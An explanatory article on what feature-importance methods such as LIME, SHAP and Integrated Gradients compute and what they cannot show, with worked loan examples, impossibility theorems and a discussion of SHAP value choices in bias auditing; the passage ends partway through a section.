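# The limits of feature-importance explanations and the feminist proposals for addressing them

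## What do feature-importance methods compute?

Feature-importance methods explain what a machine-learning model does by giving each input a numerical score for its influence. Some researchers call these scores feature attributions. The methods belong to the research field of explainable AI (XAI). Companies use them in lending, insurance, health care and the moderation of online content.

Researchers disagree about what we can learn from the numbers. Much of the disagreement is mathematical, but one line of criticism draws on feminist epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies how gender and social position affect what people know. In *Epistemic values in feature importance methods*, Hancox-Li and Kumar (2021) argue that popular methods carry values that their developers don't state. That argument is hard to evaluate without knowing what the methods calculate, which a loan application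 can illustrate.

### One applicant, two features

A model is a function, learned from data, that turns inputs into an output. Suppose a lender has one whose output is a credit score. Its inputs, or features, are an applicant's yearly income in thousands of pounds and the number of payments the applicant has missed:

credit score = 20 + 0.5 × income − 10 × missed payments

An applicant with an income of 60 and three missed payments scores 20 + 30 − 30 = 20. The lender's applicants have an average income of 50, an average of one missed payment, and therefore an average credit score of 35. The lender turns this applicant down, and the applicant asks why.

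Anyone can read this formula, but most explanation methods exist for black boxes. These are models that people cannot inspect because the owner keeps them secret, or cannot follow because they contain thousands or millions of learned numbers. The applicant's question calls for a local explanation, which concerns a single output. A regulator who wanted to know what drives the lender's scores in general would need a global explanation, which concerns the model's behaviour over many cases.

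The applicant's question also needs a comparison before it has an answer. Three missed payments count against somebody whom the lender compares with a person who missed one, and in favour of somebody whom it compares with a person who missed five. The reference input, or set of inputs, is the baseline. With the average applicant as the baseline, each feature's contribution is its weight in the formula times its distance from the average:

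| Feature | Applicant | Average | Difference | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 60 | 50 | +10 | 0.5 | +5 |
| Missed payments | 3 | 1 | +2 | −10 | −20 |
| Sum | | | | | −15 |

The sum, −15, equals the applicant's score of 20 minus the average of 35. Income raised the credit score a little, and missed payments lowered it a lot.

### What people use the scores for

Feature-importance scores are used mostly by the people who build models. Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, interviewed about fifty people at some thirty organisations. Feature importance was the most common kind of explanation in use. Most explanations went to the engineers who had built the model, who used them for debugging, by checking whether the features with the highest scores made sense. Data scientists who did not yet have such tools wanted them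 for similar reasons. One wondered whether five features would work as well as sixty. Others, at financial firms whose models have to pass an internal audit, hoped for a way to check that a model was sound.

A second use is finding bias, such as by checking whether a model relies on race or sex. The scores also serve people outside the engineering team. One company that Bhatt and colleagues interviewed stressed the need to give customers reasons for its underwriting decisions, and another organisation showed importance scores to loan officers. Applicants may also want to know what they could change to get a different decision. Researchers call such changes recourse, and *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) lists recourse among the common applications of feature importance. Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act gives people a right to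 an explanation of certain decisions, and *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) lists compliance with the Act as one of the purposes for which people have promoted these methods.

Feature-importance methods are now common in British finance. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports a survey of 118 firms, three quarters of which used AI. Of those users, 81% had some explainability method, and the two most popular were feature importance (72%) and SHAP (64%), a family of methods discussed below.

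### Permutation importance

Permutation importance is a global method, and it needs a set of past cases with known outcomes, such as former borrowers and whether they repaid. The analyst runs the model on these cases and measures its average error. Next comes a shuffle of one column, say missed payments, so that each borrower receives a number that belongs to somebody else. The column still holds the same values, but they no longer carry any information about who repaid. The analyst measures the error again and divides:

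importance = error after shuffling ÷ original error

*All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) measures a feature's importance by dividing the model's error when the feature's values are random by its error with the real values. The paper traces the idea to the statistician Leo Breiman's 2001 work. A ratio of 2 means the error doubles when random values replace the real ones, and a ratio of 1 means the model's accuracy does not depend on the feature. The ratio can fall below 1 when the model has a relationship backwards, so that random values cause less error than the real ones.

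Fisher and colleagues applied the ratio to COMPAS, a commercial system for predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, to see how far it relied on race and sex. Because the formula was secret and they could not run it, they took a broad family of models, kept those that reproduced the COMPAS scores fairly accurately, and calculated the lowest and highest ratio among them. They concluded that race, sex and possible proxies for them were probably not the dominant factors. This inference depends on the assumption that at least one of the substitute models relies on those features to the same degree as COMPAS does.

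This kind of ratio describes the model's accuracy over a whole population, so it offers little help to the applicant with three missed payments. The methods below are local, meaning that they explain individual predictions.

### Gradients

A gradient is the change in the output per unit of change in one feature while the others stay fixed. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied gradients to image classifiers. They started from a model much like the lender's, in which the output is a weighted sum of pixel values and the size of each weight shows how much that pixel matters. A deep network, which passes its input through many layers of simple calculations, is not a weighted sum, but a weighted sum approximates it very close to any one image. The weights of that approximation are the gradients, and a single backward pass through the network computes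 all of them. Arranged as a picture, they form a saliency map, which is bright wherever a small change in a pixel would change the output most.

In the loan example, the slopes are 0.5 and −10 for every applicant. They depend on the units (the first would be 0.0005 if income were measured in pounds instead of thousands of pounds), and they don't reflect how much this applicant differs from others.

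Gradients can also miss a feature's effect entirely. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) give the example of a one-feature model whose output equals the feature's value up to 1 and stays at 1 above that. When the feature goes from a baseline of 0 to an input of 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, and only that feature can have caused the change. But the curve is flat at 2, so the gradient method gives the feature a score of zero.

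### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) for models that the user can run but not open. It replaces the slope at a point with a line fitted to the model's behaviour in the neighbourhood:

1. Make many altered copies of the case, for example by deleting random words from a text or greying out random patches of a photograph.
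2. Run the model on every copy and record the outputs.
3. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original.
4. Fit a simple weighted sum to these records, using only a handful of words or patches. Its coefficients are the importance scores.

In symbols, with f for the original model, g for the simple one, z for an altered copy and π(z) for its closeness weight, step 4 looks for the g that makes

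Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

as small as possible while g uses no more than a set number of features.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that sorted messages from internet discussion groups into those about Christianity and those about atheism, and got 94% of unseen messages right. The LIME scores for one message put the weight on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words that have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those came from the atheism group. The classifier had learned an incidental difference in formatting, which a reader could spot at once from the scores but not from the accuracy figure. The scores worked well for debugging here because a person who knew the subject could recognise that the words were irrelevant to it.

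The lender's model is already a weighted sum, so a linear fit to slightly altered applicants recovers its coefficients, 0.5 and −10, exactly, however the fit weights those applicants. Günther and colleagues point out that theorems guarantee this sort of recovery for both LIME and SHAP when the model is linear. But Ribeiro and colleagues, who introduced LIME, warn that a model may be so nonlinear, even close to the case being explained, that no linear approximation is faithful to it.

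### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues repaired the flat-curve problem by looking at slopes along a whole route. Integrated Gradients starts at the baseline, moves in a straight line to the case in question, and averages each feature's slope over the journey. It then multiplies the average by the distance the feature has travelled. For an input x and a baseline x′, the score of feature i is

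IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In practice a computer replaces the integral with a sum over points on the line, and 20 to 300 of them bring the result within 5%, according to *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019). For images the usual baseline is a black picture.

In the one-feature model, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half. Multiplying the average slope, 0.5, by the distance, 2, gives the feature a score of 1, which is the full change in the output. In the loan model, the slopes are constant, so income gets 0.5 × 10 = +5 and missed payments get −10 × 2 = −20.

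Many curved paths also lead from the baseline to the input, and each would define a different method. Sundararajan and colleagues defended the straight path as the only one that always treats interchangeable features alike. Other researchers later found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) then gave four sets of requirements, each of which only integrated gradients meets within a class of competing methods.

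### Shapley values and SHAP

SHAP is based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its members. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) treats the features as the team and the model's output as the earnings. A feature's share is its average contribution over all orders in which the features can be added.

Two features can be added in two orders. Before the lender knows anything about the applicant, the best guess at the credit score is the average, 35. Adding the income of 60 raises the guess to 40, and then adding the three missed payments lowers it to 20, so income contributes +5 and missed payments −20. In the other order, the missed payments lower the guess from 35 to 15, and the income then raises it to 20. The contributions are the same in both orders, so their averages are also +5 and −20.

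For the general formula, let F be the set of all features and S any group of them that leaves out feature i. Write v(S) for the expected output when the model has the applicant's values for the features in S and no others. The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (|F| − |S| − 1)! ÷ |F|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every such group S, |S| is the number of features in it, and the exclamation mark is the factorial (3! = 3 × 2 × 1). The second bracket is what feature i adds when it joins the group. The first is the share of all orders in which exactly that group comes before i: |S|! arrangements of the features ahead of it, times the arrangements of those behind it, out of |F|! in total. For income the groups are the empty one and the one that holds only missed payments, each with a share of one half, so φ = ½ × (40 − 35) + ½ × (20 − 15) = 5.

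This calculation treats income and missed payments as unrelated. If people on low incomes miss more payments, knowing one changes the best guess about the other, so the analyst has to choose how to fill in an absent feature.

Lundberg and Lee justify the rule with a theorem. Among methods that explain an output as a sum of contributions, only Shapley values meet three conditions. First, the contributions plus the starting value must equal the output. Second, an absent feature must get zero. Third, if a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before in every combination with the others, its score must not fall.

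Calculating Shapley values exactly takes a lot of computation because the number of groups doubles with every feature, and thirty features make more than a billion. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that exact calculation is NP-hard, so no known general procedure stays fast as the number of features grows, and software approximates the values instead. Kernel SHAP runs the model on a sample of groups and fits a weighted sum to the results, as LIME does, but with weights that Lundberg and Lee derived so that the coefficients come out as Shapley values. Tree SHAP is a version for models made of decision trees.

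### Completeness and linearity

Two requirements matter for what researchers have since proved about these methods, and Integrated Gradients and SHAP satisfy both. Completeness requires the scores to add up to the difference between the model's output and its baseline output:

φ₁ + φ₂ + … = f(x) − average of f over the baseline

In the loan example, the scores satisfy completeness because they add up to the difference between the model's output and its baseline output, 5 − 20 = 20 − 35. Raw gradients do not, since 0.5 − 10 is −9.5 rather than −15. Bhatt and colleagues report that the organisation that showed scores to its loan officers judged its explanations by completeness.

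Linearity has two definitions in the literature. Sundararajan and colleagues require that if someone blends two models, for example half of each, the scores for the blend are the same blend of the two models' scores. Bilodeau and colleagues define linearity for models without interactions, meaning models in which the effect of one feature never depends on the value of another. Such a model is a sum of terms with one feature each, and linearity requires every feature to get the score it would get if its term were the whole model.

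In the loan example, every method that is both complete and linear must give the same two scores, whether or not it uses routes or orders. Linearity means that income's score is the same as it would be for the term 0.5 × income alone. That term is 30 for the applicant and 25 on average, so completeness requires that income, its only feature, receive the whole difference, +5. The same steps give −20 for missed payments.

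### Why the loan is easy to read, and what changes without it

The applicant can use the contributions of +5 and −20 to work out how to raise their credit score. Income stands 10 above the average and contributes 5, so each extra thousand pounds adds half a point, at any income and with any record of missed payments. An income of 90 would raise the score to the average of 35, and two fewer missed payments would instead raise it to 40. The weights are the same for everybody, so a local explanation is also a global one here. An applicant with an income of exactly 50 would get a zero for income because 50 is the average, even though the model uses income in every decision.

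This agreement depends on the formula being linear and having no interactions. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example where the methods disagree. Suppose the output is the smaller of two features, as when a lender grants the lower of two credit limits. The baseline is 0 for both features and the input is 1 and 3, so the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients follows a straight line from the baseline to the input. The first feature is always the smaller one along that line, so it gets the whole point. The Shapley rule adds the features one at a time and gives the point to the one added second, because the minimum stays at 0 until both are in place. Averaged over the two orders, each feature gets one half. Under both methods, the scores add up to the full change in output. Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed Integrated Gradients, call it "somewhat subjective to prefer one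 result over the other".

Lenders can rarely limit themselves to linear models. The most common type of model in the Bank of England survey, at 32% of all uses, was gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees and can contain interactions between features throughout. Importance scores are harder to interpret for such a model than for the one in the loan example. Someone also has to decide what the scores should show. Researchers who introduce new methods tend to call properties such as completeness desirable without elaborating, and Hancox-Li and Kumar respond by asking, "Desirable to whom? For what purposes?"

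## Why can models that behave differently get the same score?

Completeness requires the scores to add up to the difference between the model's output and its baseline output, but a rejected applicant usually wants to know how the output would change if one feature changed. In the lender's linear model, the scores help answer that question too, because changing a feature affects the output at the same rate everywhere. In a nonlinear model, the scores may be unrelated to the effect of changing a feature.

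### One feature, one score, three models

Suppose a model f has a single feature, x, and we want to explain its output at x = 0 against a baseline of x = 2. A complete method's scores must add up to the difference between those two outputs. Since x is the only feature, every complete method must give it the score f(0) − f(2).

Model A outputs 0 at x = 0, rises linearly to 1 at x = 1, and falls back to 0 at x = 2. Model B does the reverse, falling to −1 at x = 1 and returning to 0 at x = 2. Model C outputs 0 throughout. The score is 0 − 0 = 0 for all three. Someone at x = 0 who wants a slightly higher output should raise x under model A but not under model B, and changing x under model C would have no effect. They cannot tell from the score which case applies to them.

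If model A stays the same up to x = 1 but falls to −5 at x = 2, the score becomes 0 − (−5) = 5, even though raising x from 0 to 1 has the same effect as before.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Output at 2 (baseline) | Slope just above 0 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A, altered | 0 | 1 | −5 | 1 | 5 |

The slope distinguishes the first three models, but it stays the same when the far end of model A changes, so it would mislead anyone who planned to move from 0 to 2.

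### The theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this happens with every complete and linear method, as long as the models can be moderately complicated. They consider a user who wants to know how the output changes when one feature moves within a distance δ of its present value, and they treat the question as a hypothesis test between two claims. For recourse, the null hypothesis might be that raising the feature raises the output, and the alternative that raising it lowers the output. Another common task is to look for spurious features, such as a watermark on an X-ray, which a model should ignore. There the null hypothesis is that the output does not respond to the feature, and the alternative is that it responds by at least some set amount.

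The user sees the scores and nothing else. Any rule that turns scores into a verdict counts as a test, even one that involves tossing a coin. Write h for the probability that the user, having seen the scores, rejects the null hypothesis. Two numbers measure how good the rule is:

- Specificity is the probability that the user keeps the null hypothesis when it is true.
- Sensitivity is the probability that the user rejects it when the alternative is true.

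Both refer to the least favourable model, so a rule gets a high mark only if it works for every model that fits the hypothesis. A perfect rule has a specificity and a sensitivity of 1. A coin toss has 0.5 for each, and a user who always rejects has 0 and 1. In general the two numbers add up to 1 for anyone who ignores the scores, and Bilodeau and colleagues call this random guessing. Their theorem is that for every complete and linear method, and for every rule,

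specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

SHAP and Integrated Gradients are complete and linear, so a user who relies on their scores alone has no better guarantee of being right about the model's behavior than a user who guesses.

The theorem needs two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary continuously around the case, and the baseline must include some values outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about. When the training data serve as the baseline, a single training example outside the neighbourhood is enough. Second, the set of possible models must include ones that behave in the relevant way near the case and continue in straight lines, with a bend or two, further out. Neural networks made of ReLU units meet this condition at moderate size. A ReLU unit outputs zero up to a threshold and follows a straight line above it, so networks of them can reproduce any function made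 of straight pieces. Linear models don't meet the condition because they cannot bend, so the theorem doesn't apply to the loan example.

### Why the proof works

The proof generalises the change to model A. Choose any behaviour g for the neighbourhood and any target score φ. Then build a model that ignores all the other features, follows g inside the neighbourhood, and continues outside it as a straight line with slope β. Linearity means that the other features make no difference to this feature's score, and completeness then gives

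score = g(x) − average of f over the baseline

The first term does not depend on β, but the second does, because part of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood, where the line is. So some value of β makes the score equal to φ.

The same construction, with the same φ, gives one model for a g that rises and another for a g that falls. The two models get identical scores, so the user rejects the null hypothesis with the same probability h for both. The rising model satisfies the null hypothesis, so the specificity is at most 1 − h. The falling model satisfies the alternative, so the sensitivity is at most h. Specificity and sensitivity therefore add up to at most 1.

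Therefore, neither a positive score nor a score of zero shows how the output would respond if the feature were changed. A positive score doesn't show that raising the feature would raise the output, and the output may be sensitive to a feature that scores zero. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which Liu and others took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the hazard ratio for survival. But a Shapley value is an average, so it can be close to zero because a criterion helps in some combinations of criteria and harms in others.

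The gradient avoids this problem for very small changes. Bilodeau and colleagues show that, for any model with a slope at the point in question, the gradient can be used to answer the sensitivity question with perfect specificity and sensitivity within a small enough neighbourhood. SHAP and Integrated Gradients can fail on the same question however small the neighbourhood, because the distant baseline still affects their scores.

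### Average cases and trained networks

A method could fail for the least favourable model and still be right most of the time. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also look at averages, starting with a simple family of models. One such model is f(x) = ax² − x, where a is drawn at random from the standard bell curve. Suppose the case is x = 1 and the baseline has an average of 0 and an average square of 0.75. The slope at x = 1 is 2a − 1, which is positive when a is above 0.5. The score is (a − 1) − 0.75a = 0.25a − 1, which is positive only when a is above 4. When a is between 0.5 and 4, as it is in about 31% of draws, the output rises with x but the score is negative. Bilodeau and colleagues put the share of wrong signs for such models between a quarter and a half.

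They also ran experiments on eight standard datasets. Five were tables (wine origins, credit approvals, chess outcomes, proteins in *E. coli* and the ages of abalone) and three were sets of small images (handwritten digits, clothing and everyday objects). For each dataset, they trained ten neural networks from different random starting points and calculated scores for 20 test examples.

To measure how a network responded to a feature, they made 20 copies of the example, varying only that feature by up to a tenth of its range in each direction. In the recourse test, the right answer was to raise the feature if the half of the copies with higher values of it had a higher average output. In the test for spurious features, a feature counted as influential if varying it moved the output more than 80% of comparable changes did. They then checked how well the scores predicted these answers at 40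 cut-offs.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Integrated Gradients mostly did worse with a baseline that set all features to zero than with one that set them to their minimum. Gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over slightly altered copies of the case) did much better than guessing on some tabular tasks but no better on many others. On the images, every method was close to guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that the networks for tabular data were simple enough for the slope at a case to be a fair guide to the model's behavior a little further away.

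*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) helps explain this pattern by showing that eight popular methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP, plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, all approximate the model with a simpler function. The methods differ in the neighbourhood they cover and in how they measure error, and none can be the best for every neighbourhood. A method whose neighbourhood extends to a distant baseline is therefore an odd choice for a question about changes of 10%.

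The image result is limited because the test treated each pixel as a separate feature, while people who read saliency maps tend to look at whole regions. The experiments also covered only neural networks, so they give no direct evidence about the gradient-boosted models common in British finance.

### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know, then running the model until the answer is clear. Running models A, B and C once at x = 0.5 is enough to distinguish them, because their outputs are 0.5, −0.5 and 0.

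For spurious features they work out how many runs a user needs. The user tries n random values of the feature within a distance δ and concludes that the model responds to it if at least one of them moves the output enough. This never raises a false alarm, so its specificity is 1. If ε is the smallest effect worth finding and L is the fastest rate at which the output can change, then

sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε ÷ (L × δ))ⁿ

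If the user wants to detect a 1% change in the output when the feature moves by up to 5%, and L is 1, the fraction is 0.02 ÷ 0.05 = 0.4, and five runs give a sensitivity of 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%. The number of runs needed rises exponentially when several features may have to move together. For a watermark of ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues need roughly 20,000 runs to get a sensitivity above 90%. A company testing its own model can do that many, though the guarantee also depends on knowing L.

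A rejected applicant can't run the lender's model. Outsiders could, however, pool the decisions and explanations they have received and check whether these are consistent with each other. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) prove upper and lower bounds on the number of queries such an audit needs, and they are not optimistic about such audits.

### Does the explanation narrow down the model?

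Bilodeau and colleagues start from a particular question about the model, while Günther and colleagues ask whether an explanation helps with any question. They begin with the set of models that are possible given what the user already knows, for example that the lender uses a decision tree. The lender's decision rules out models that would have produced a different output for this applicant. The explanation then rules out models that would have been explained differently. An explanation is non-trivial if it rules out at least one model. To be informative, it must also leave a less complex set of models.

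Complexity here means the ability to fit noise. Pick n cases at random, toss a coin to label each of them +1 or −1, and find the model in the set whose outputs match the labels best. The average quality of the best match is the set's Rademacher complexity:

Rₙ = average of [ largest value of (1/n) × Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ]

where σᵢ is the label of case xᵢ and the search for the largest value runs over all models f in the set. If the set can match random labels as well after the explanation as before it, the user has made no real progress in working out how the model treats other cases.

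A linear model's output and gradient at one point determine the entire function, so the explanation is highly informative. The gradient is nearly useless for three-level decision trees, because a tree's output changes in steps and its slope is zero almost everywhere. A gradient of zero rules out only the few trees that have a step exactly where the applicant is.

Günther and colleagues prove similar results for two other kinds of explanation, anchors and counterfactuals. An anchor is a rule, such as "income below 40 and more than two missed payments", together with the share of cases under the rule that get the same decision. A counterfactual is a similar case that gets a different decision.

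| Explanation | Informative for | Not informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | linear functions; functions with limited slope and limited curvature; polynomials with limited degree and coefficients | all differentiable functions; all polynomials; linear functions with tiny wiggles |
| SHAP | decision trees with a maximum depth | decision trees of any depth; sums of one-feature trees of any depth |
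| Anchor with exceptions | decision trees with a maximum depth | decision trees of any depth |
| Counterfactual | decision trees with a maximum depth | decision trees of any depth; all continuous functions |

The result for SHAP is less obvious than the one for gradients, because a SHAP value depends on the model's outputs across much of the data. Those outputs affect it only through their overall average and through cases that share at least one exact feature value with the applicant. A very deep tree can give almost every other case a tiny region of its own, so it can match any labels on a sample of other cases without changing the applicant's SHAP values.

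Models without interactions can also behave differently and get the same score. In such a model, SHAP recovers each feature's term exactly at the input being explained. But if a term can change arbitrarily from one value to the next, a user who knows what an income of 60 contributes can't infer anything about what an income of 61 contributes.

### What makes an explanation informative

One remedy is for the developer to guarantee certain properties of the model. If the user knows that the tree is shallow, or that the slope cannot change quickly, then the model's behavior at one point limits how it can behave nearby. Gradients require a limit on curvature as well as slope, because a gentle slope can still reverse direction within a tiny distance.

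The other remedy is to add a guarantee about how much the explanation varies near the case. A gradient explanation is locally stable if, within a stated distance of the case, the gradients at any two points differ by no more than a fixed multiple of the distance between them. Günther and colleagues prove that a gradient with this guarantee is informative for all differentiable functions with limited slope. A later paper, *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026), extends the idea to SHAP. It adds a region around the case and a tolerance for each feature, and within the region each SHAP value may vary by no more than its tolerance. The explanation is informative if the region contains a non-negligible share of the data and the tolerances are small enough. Anchors without exceptions also describe a whole region,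 and for much the same reason they are informative even for trees of any depth.

However, "informative" is a yes-or-no property, and an explanation can qualify while telling us very little. For trees, any maximum depth satisfies the condition. A gradient-boosted model that adds up 1,000 trees of six levels is equivalent to a single tree of at most 6,000 levels, so it qualifies. But the proof relies on samples of at least 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ cases to detect the reduction in complexity. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that they have no measure of how much information an explanation carries, and that it is unclear how simple a model has to be for practical purposes.

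### Are real models this badly behaved?

Both sets of proofs allow for models that nobody would set out to build. If training favours smooth, sensible functions, the scores could still be a decent guide in practice, though not a guaranteed one.

The experiments partly support this view for gradients and LIME on tabular data. These methods beat guessing on some tasks, which was possible only because the trained networks were better behaved than the theorems require. SHAP and Integrated Gradients mostly stayed close to guessing on the same networks. Even simple models can make them fail. Model A has a single bend, and *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) gives further examples with just two features. It also describes cases in which SHAP gives weight to features that are irrelevant to a prediction and none to features that are relevant. *Regional Explanations*, by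 Amoukou and Brunel, finds that Shapley values and LIME are unreliable at detecting locally important features even when the calculation is exact and the features are independent, so shortcuts in the software don't explain these failures.

A medical example in the explanation-card paper shows how this can affect a careful reader. A doctor looks at a plot of SHAP values for age from a model that predicts heart disease. A 43-year-old patient has a value of −0.22, and most patients of about that age have values between −0.3 and −0.1. Patients of 53 have values around zero. For some patients, the prediction would not be higher if they were older, even though the plot suggests it would. The paper shows one whose neighbours' SHAP values rise with age, although the model's output falls when age increases and everything else stays the same. The plot shows only the SHAP value for age, but a change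 in age also alters the SHAP values of other features, such as whether exercise brings on chest pain.

Günther and colleagues concede that a bank is unlikely to use a wildly irregular decision function, but they argue that the person who receives the explanation cannot assume this or check it from the explanation. This seems right, and it limits how reassuring the tabular results can be. Gradients and LIME worked on some tasks and failed on others, and a user who has only the scores does not know which kind of task they have.

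### What the scores do establish

A score correctly measures how the model's output differs from its output at the baseline. The 5 for the altered model A is exactly how much higher the output is at x = 0 than at x = 2. With several features, the total of their scores measures this difference just as exactly, but whenever the features interact, the split between them depends on the method's rule.

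An auditor who finds a non-zero SHAP value for race can conclude that the model uses race somewhere, provided that the calculation is exact and fills in absent features independently of the known ones. If a model ignores a feature completely, adding that feature never changes the expected output, so its SHAP value must be zero.

It is risky to infer that a model ignores a feature because the feature's SHAP values are small. Scientists often do this when they average the size of a feature's SHAP values over a dataset and drop the features with low averages. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) gives an example of a model with two features whose data all lie on a ring. One feature's SHAP value is zero at every point on the ring, although the output there clearly varies with that feature. This can happen because SHAP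 combines feature values from different cases, which can produce combinations that never occur, such as a 20-year-old with thirty years of credit history. The model's outputs for these combinations can cancel out its real dependence on the feature.

A simple remedy is to shuffle each column of the data separately before calculating the SHAP values, so that the average also includes the unrealistic combinations. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that a low average then means that dropping the feature will make little difference. Their proof also holds when Kernel SHAP is used, even if its estimates are far from the true Shapley values.

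If a model is additive, meaning that its features don't interact, a plot of SHAP values shows exactly how the output varies with a feature, up to a constant. A reader can then use the plot to predict what would happen if the feature changed. Few models are additive everywhere, but a model may be nearly additive among similar patients, and the explanation-card paper includes a way to check. The provider takes the patient's 50 nearest neighbours, varies the age of each while holding everything else fixed, and draws the largest and smallest resulting changes in the output as a band around the plot. The doctor can use the plot to see how the prediction depends on age only if the band is narrow. The provider has to run this check because it requires access to the model.

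An exact score describes the model, but it may still be misleading about the world. If a clinic weighs patients with their clothes on and records the weight of the clothes separately, a good model of disease risk will subtract the clothes' weight from the total. The clothes' weight then gets a non-zero score, although it has no connection with the disease. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2026) lists SHAP, LIME, Integrated Gradients, plain gradients and permutation importance among the methods that give weight to suppressors. Several of them do so even in linear models, where the scores are most reliable.

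## Why can one prediction get different scores?

A model needs a value for every feature, so a method that measures how much income mattered to the lender's model has to replace income with another value instead of removing it. Integrated Gradients uses the baseline value. SHAP averages over many substitute values from the data, and the analyst decides which values qualify. When features are correlated, this decision can change a feature's score from zero to half of the total.

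### Two ways to fill in a missing feature

Suppose the analyst knows that an applicant has an income of 60 and wants the expected credit score without knowing about missed payments. The analyst can take the number of missed payments from all past applicants, whatever they earned. This is called the interventional choice because it resembles setting income to 60 while leaving everything else unchanged. The analyst can instead use only past applicants who also earned 60. This is the observational choice, which preserves the correlation between income and missed payments. Many papers call these choices marginal and conditional, respectively. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that the two choices give the same result only when the features are independent.

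The difference is easiest to see with two features that are always equal. Let the model be f(x1, x2) = x1, so that it ignores x2 completely. The average of both features is 0, and the case to explain is (1, 1). SHAP needs the expected output for each state of knowledge:

| What the analyst knows | Interventional | Observational |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| x1 = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 = 1 | 0 | 1 |
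| Both | 1 | 1 |

The two columns differ only in the third row. Under the interventional choice, learning x2 gives no information about x1, so the best guess at the output stays at 0. Under the observational choice, x2 = 1 implies x1 = 1. The interventional scores are 1 for x1 and 0 for x2, because x1 adds the whole point whichever feature comes first. The observational scores are ½ each, because the first feature adds the whole point and the second adds nothing. Both pairs of scores satisfy completeness.

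A second model, f(x1, x2) = x2, gives the same output as the first for every case that can occur. Its observational scores are also ½ and ½, but its interventional scores are 0 and 1. Observational scores depend only on the model's outputs for realistic cases, so they can't be used to tell which of two identical columns the formula contains. Interventional scores can be used for this only because they include the model's outputs for cases such as (1, 0), which never occur.

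Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the observational average, but their Kernel SHAP procedure calculates the interventional one. Researchers still disagree about which is standard. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) describes the interventional choice as dominant and built into the most common software, while *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the observational choice standard. Recent releases of Tree SHAP default to the interventional choice, according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), so a lender that keeps the default settings will probably get interventional scores.

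### Postcode and race

Suppose a lending model uses postcode but not race, and the two are correlated. An auditor adds a column for race to the data and calculates SHAP values. The interventional score for race is zero for every applicant, but the observational score is generally nonzero, because knowing someone's race changes the best guess about their postcode and therefore their credit score.

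In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) connect this to redlining, in which lenders avoid whole neighbourhoods because of who lives there. A lender can leave race out of the model and still disadvantage a racial group through postcode, and an auditor with only interventional scores would see a zero for race. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) show the same effect with health records from 25,535 Americans. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, leaving out body mass index. Body mass index got an interventional score of zero but a clearly non-zero observational score, because it is correlated with features the model uses.

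An observational score for race is weak evidence of redlining, though. Race would also get a nonzero score if the model used only income and average incomes differed between racial groups. The score also wouldn't show whether the model contained race itself or a near-perfect stand-in for it. Chen and colleagues concede that an auditor can look for stand-ins in simpler ways, such as checking correlations directly.

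The auditor first has to decide what it would mean for race not to matter. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) distinguishes several meanings of "importance". In one sense, race is irrelevant if changing it alone never changes the output, which is true of the postcode model. But the same model can badly violate demographic parity, a common definition of fairness that requires predictions to be statistically independent of race.

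### True to the model or true to the data

Chen and colleagues argue that the right choice depends on what the scores are for. Interventional scores are "true to the model" and suit people who want to know how a particular model works, while observational scores are "true to the data" and suit people who use a model to study the world. They support this with two experiments.

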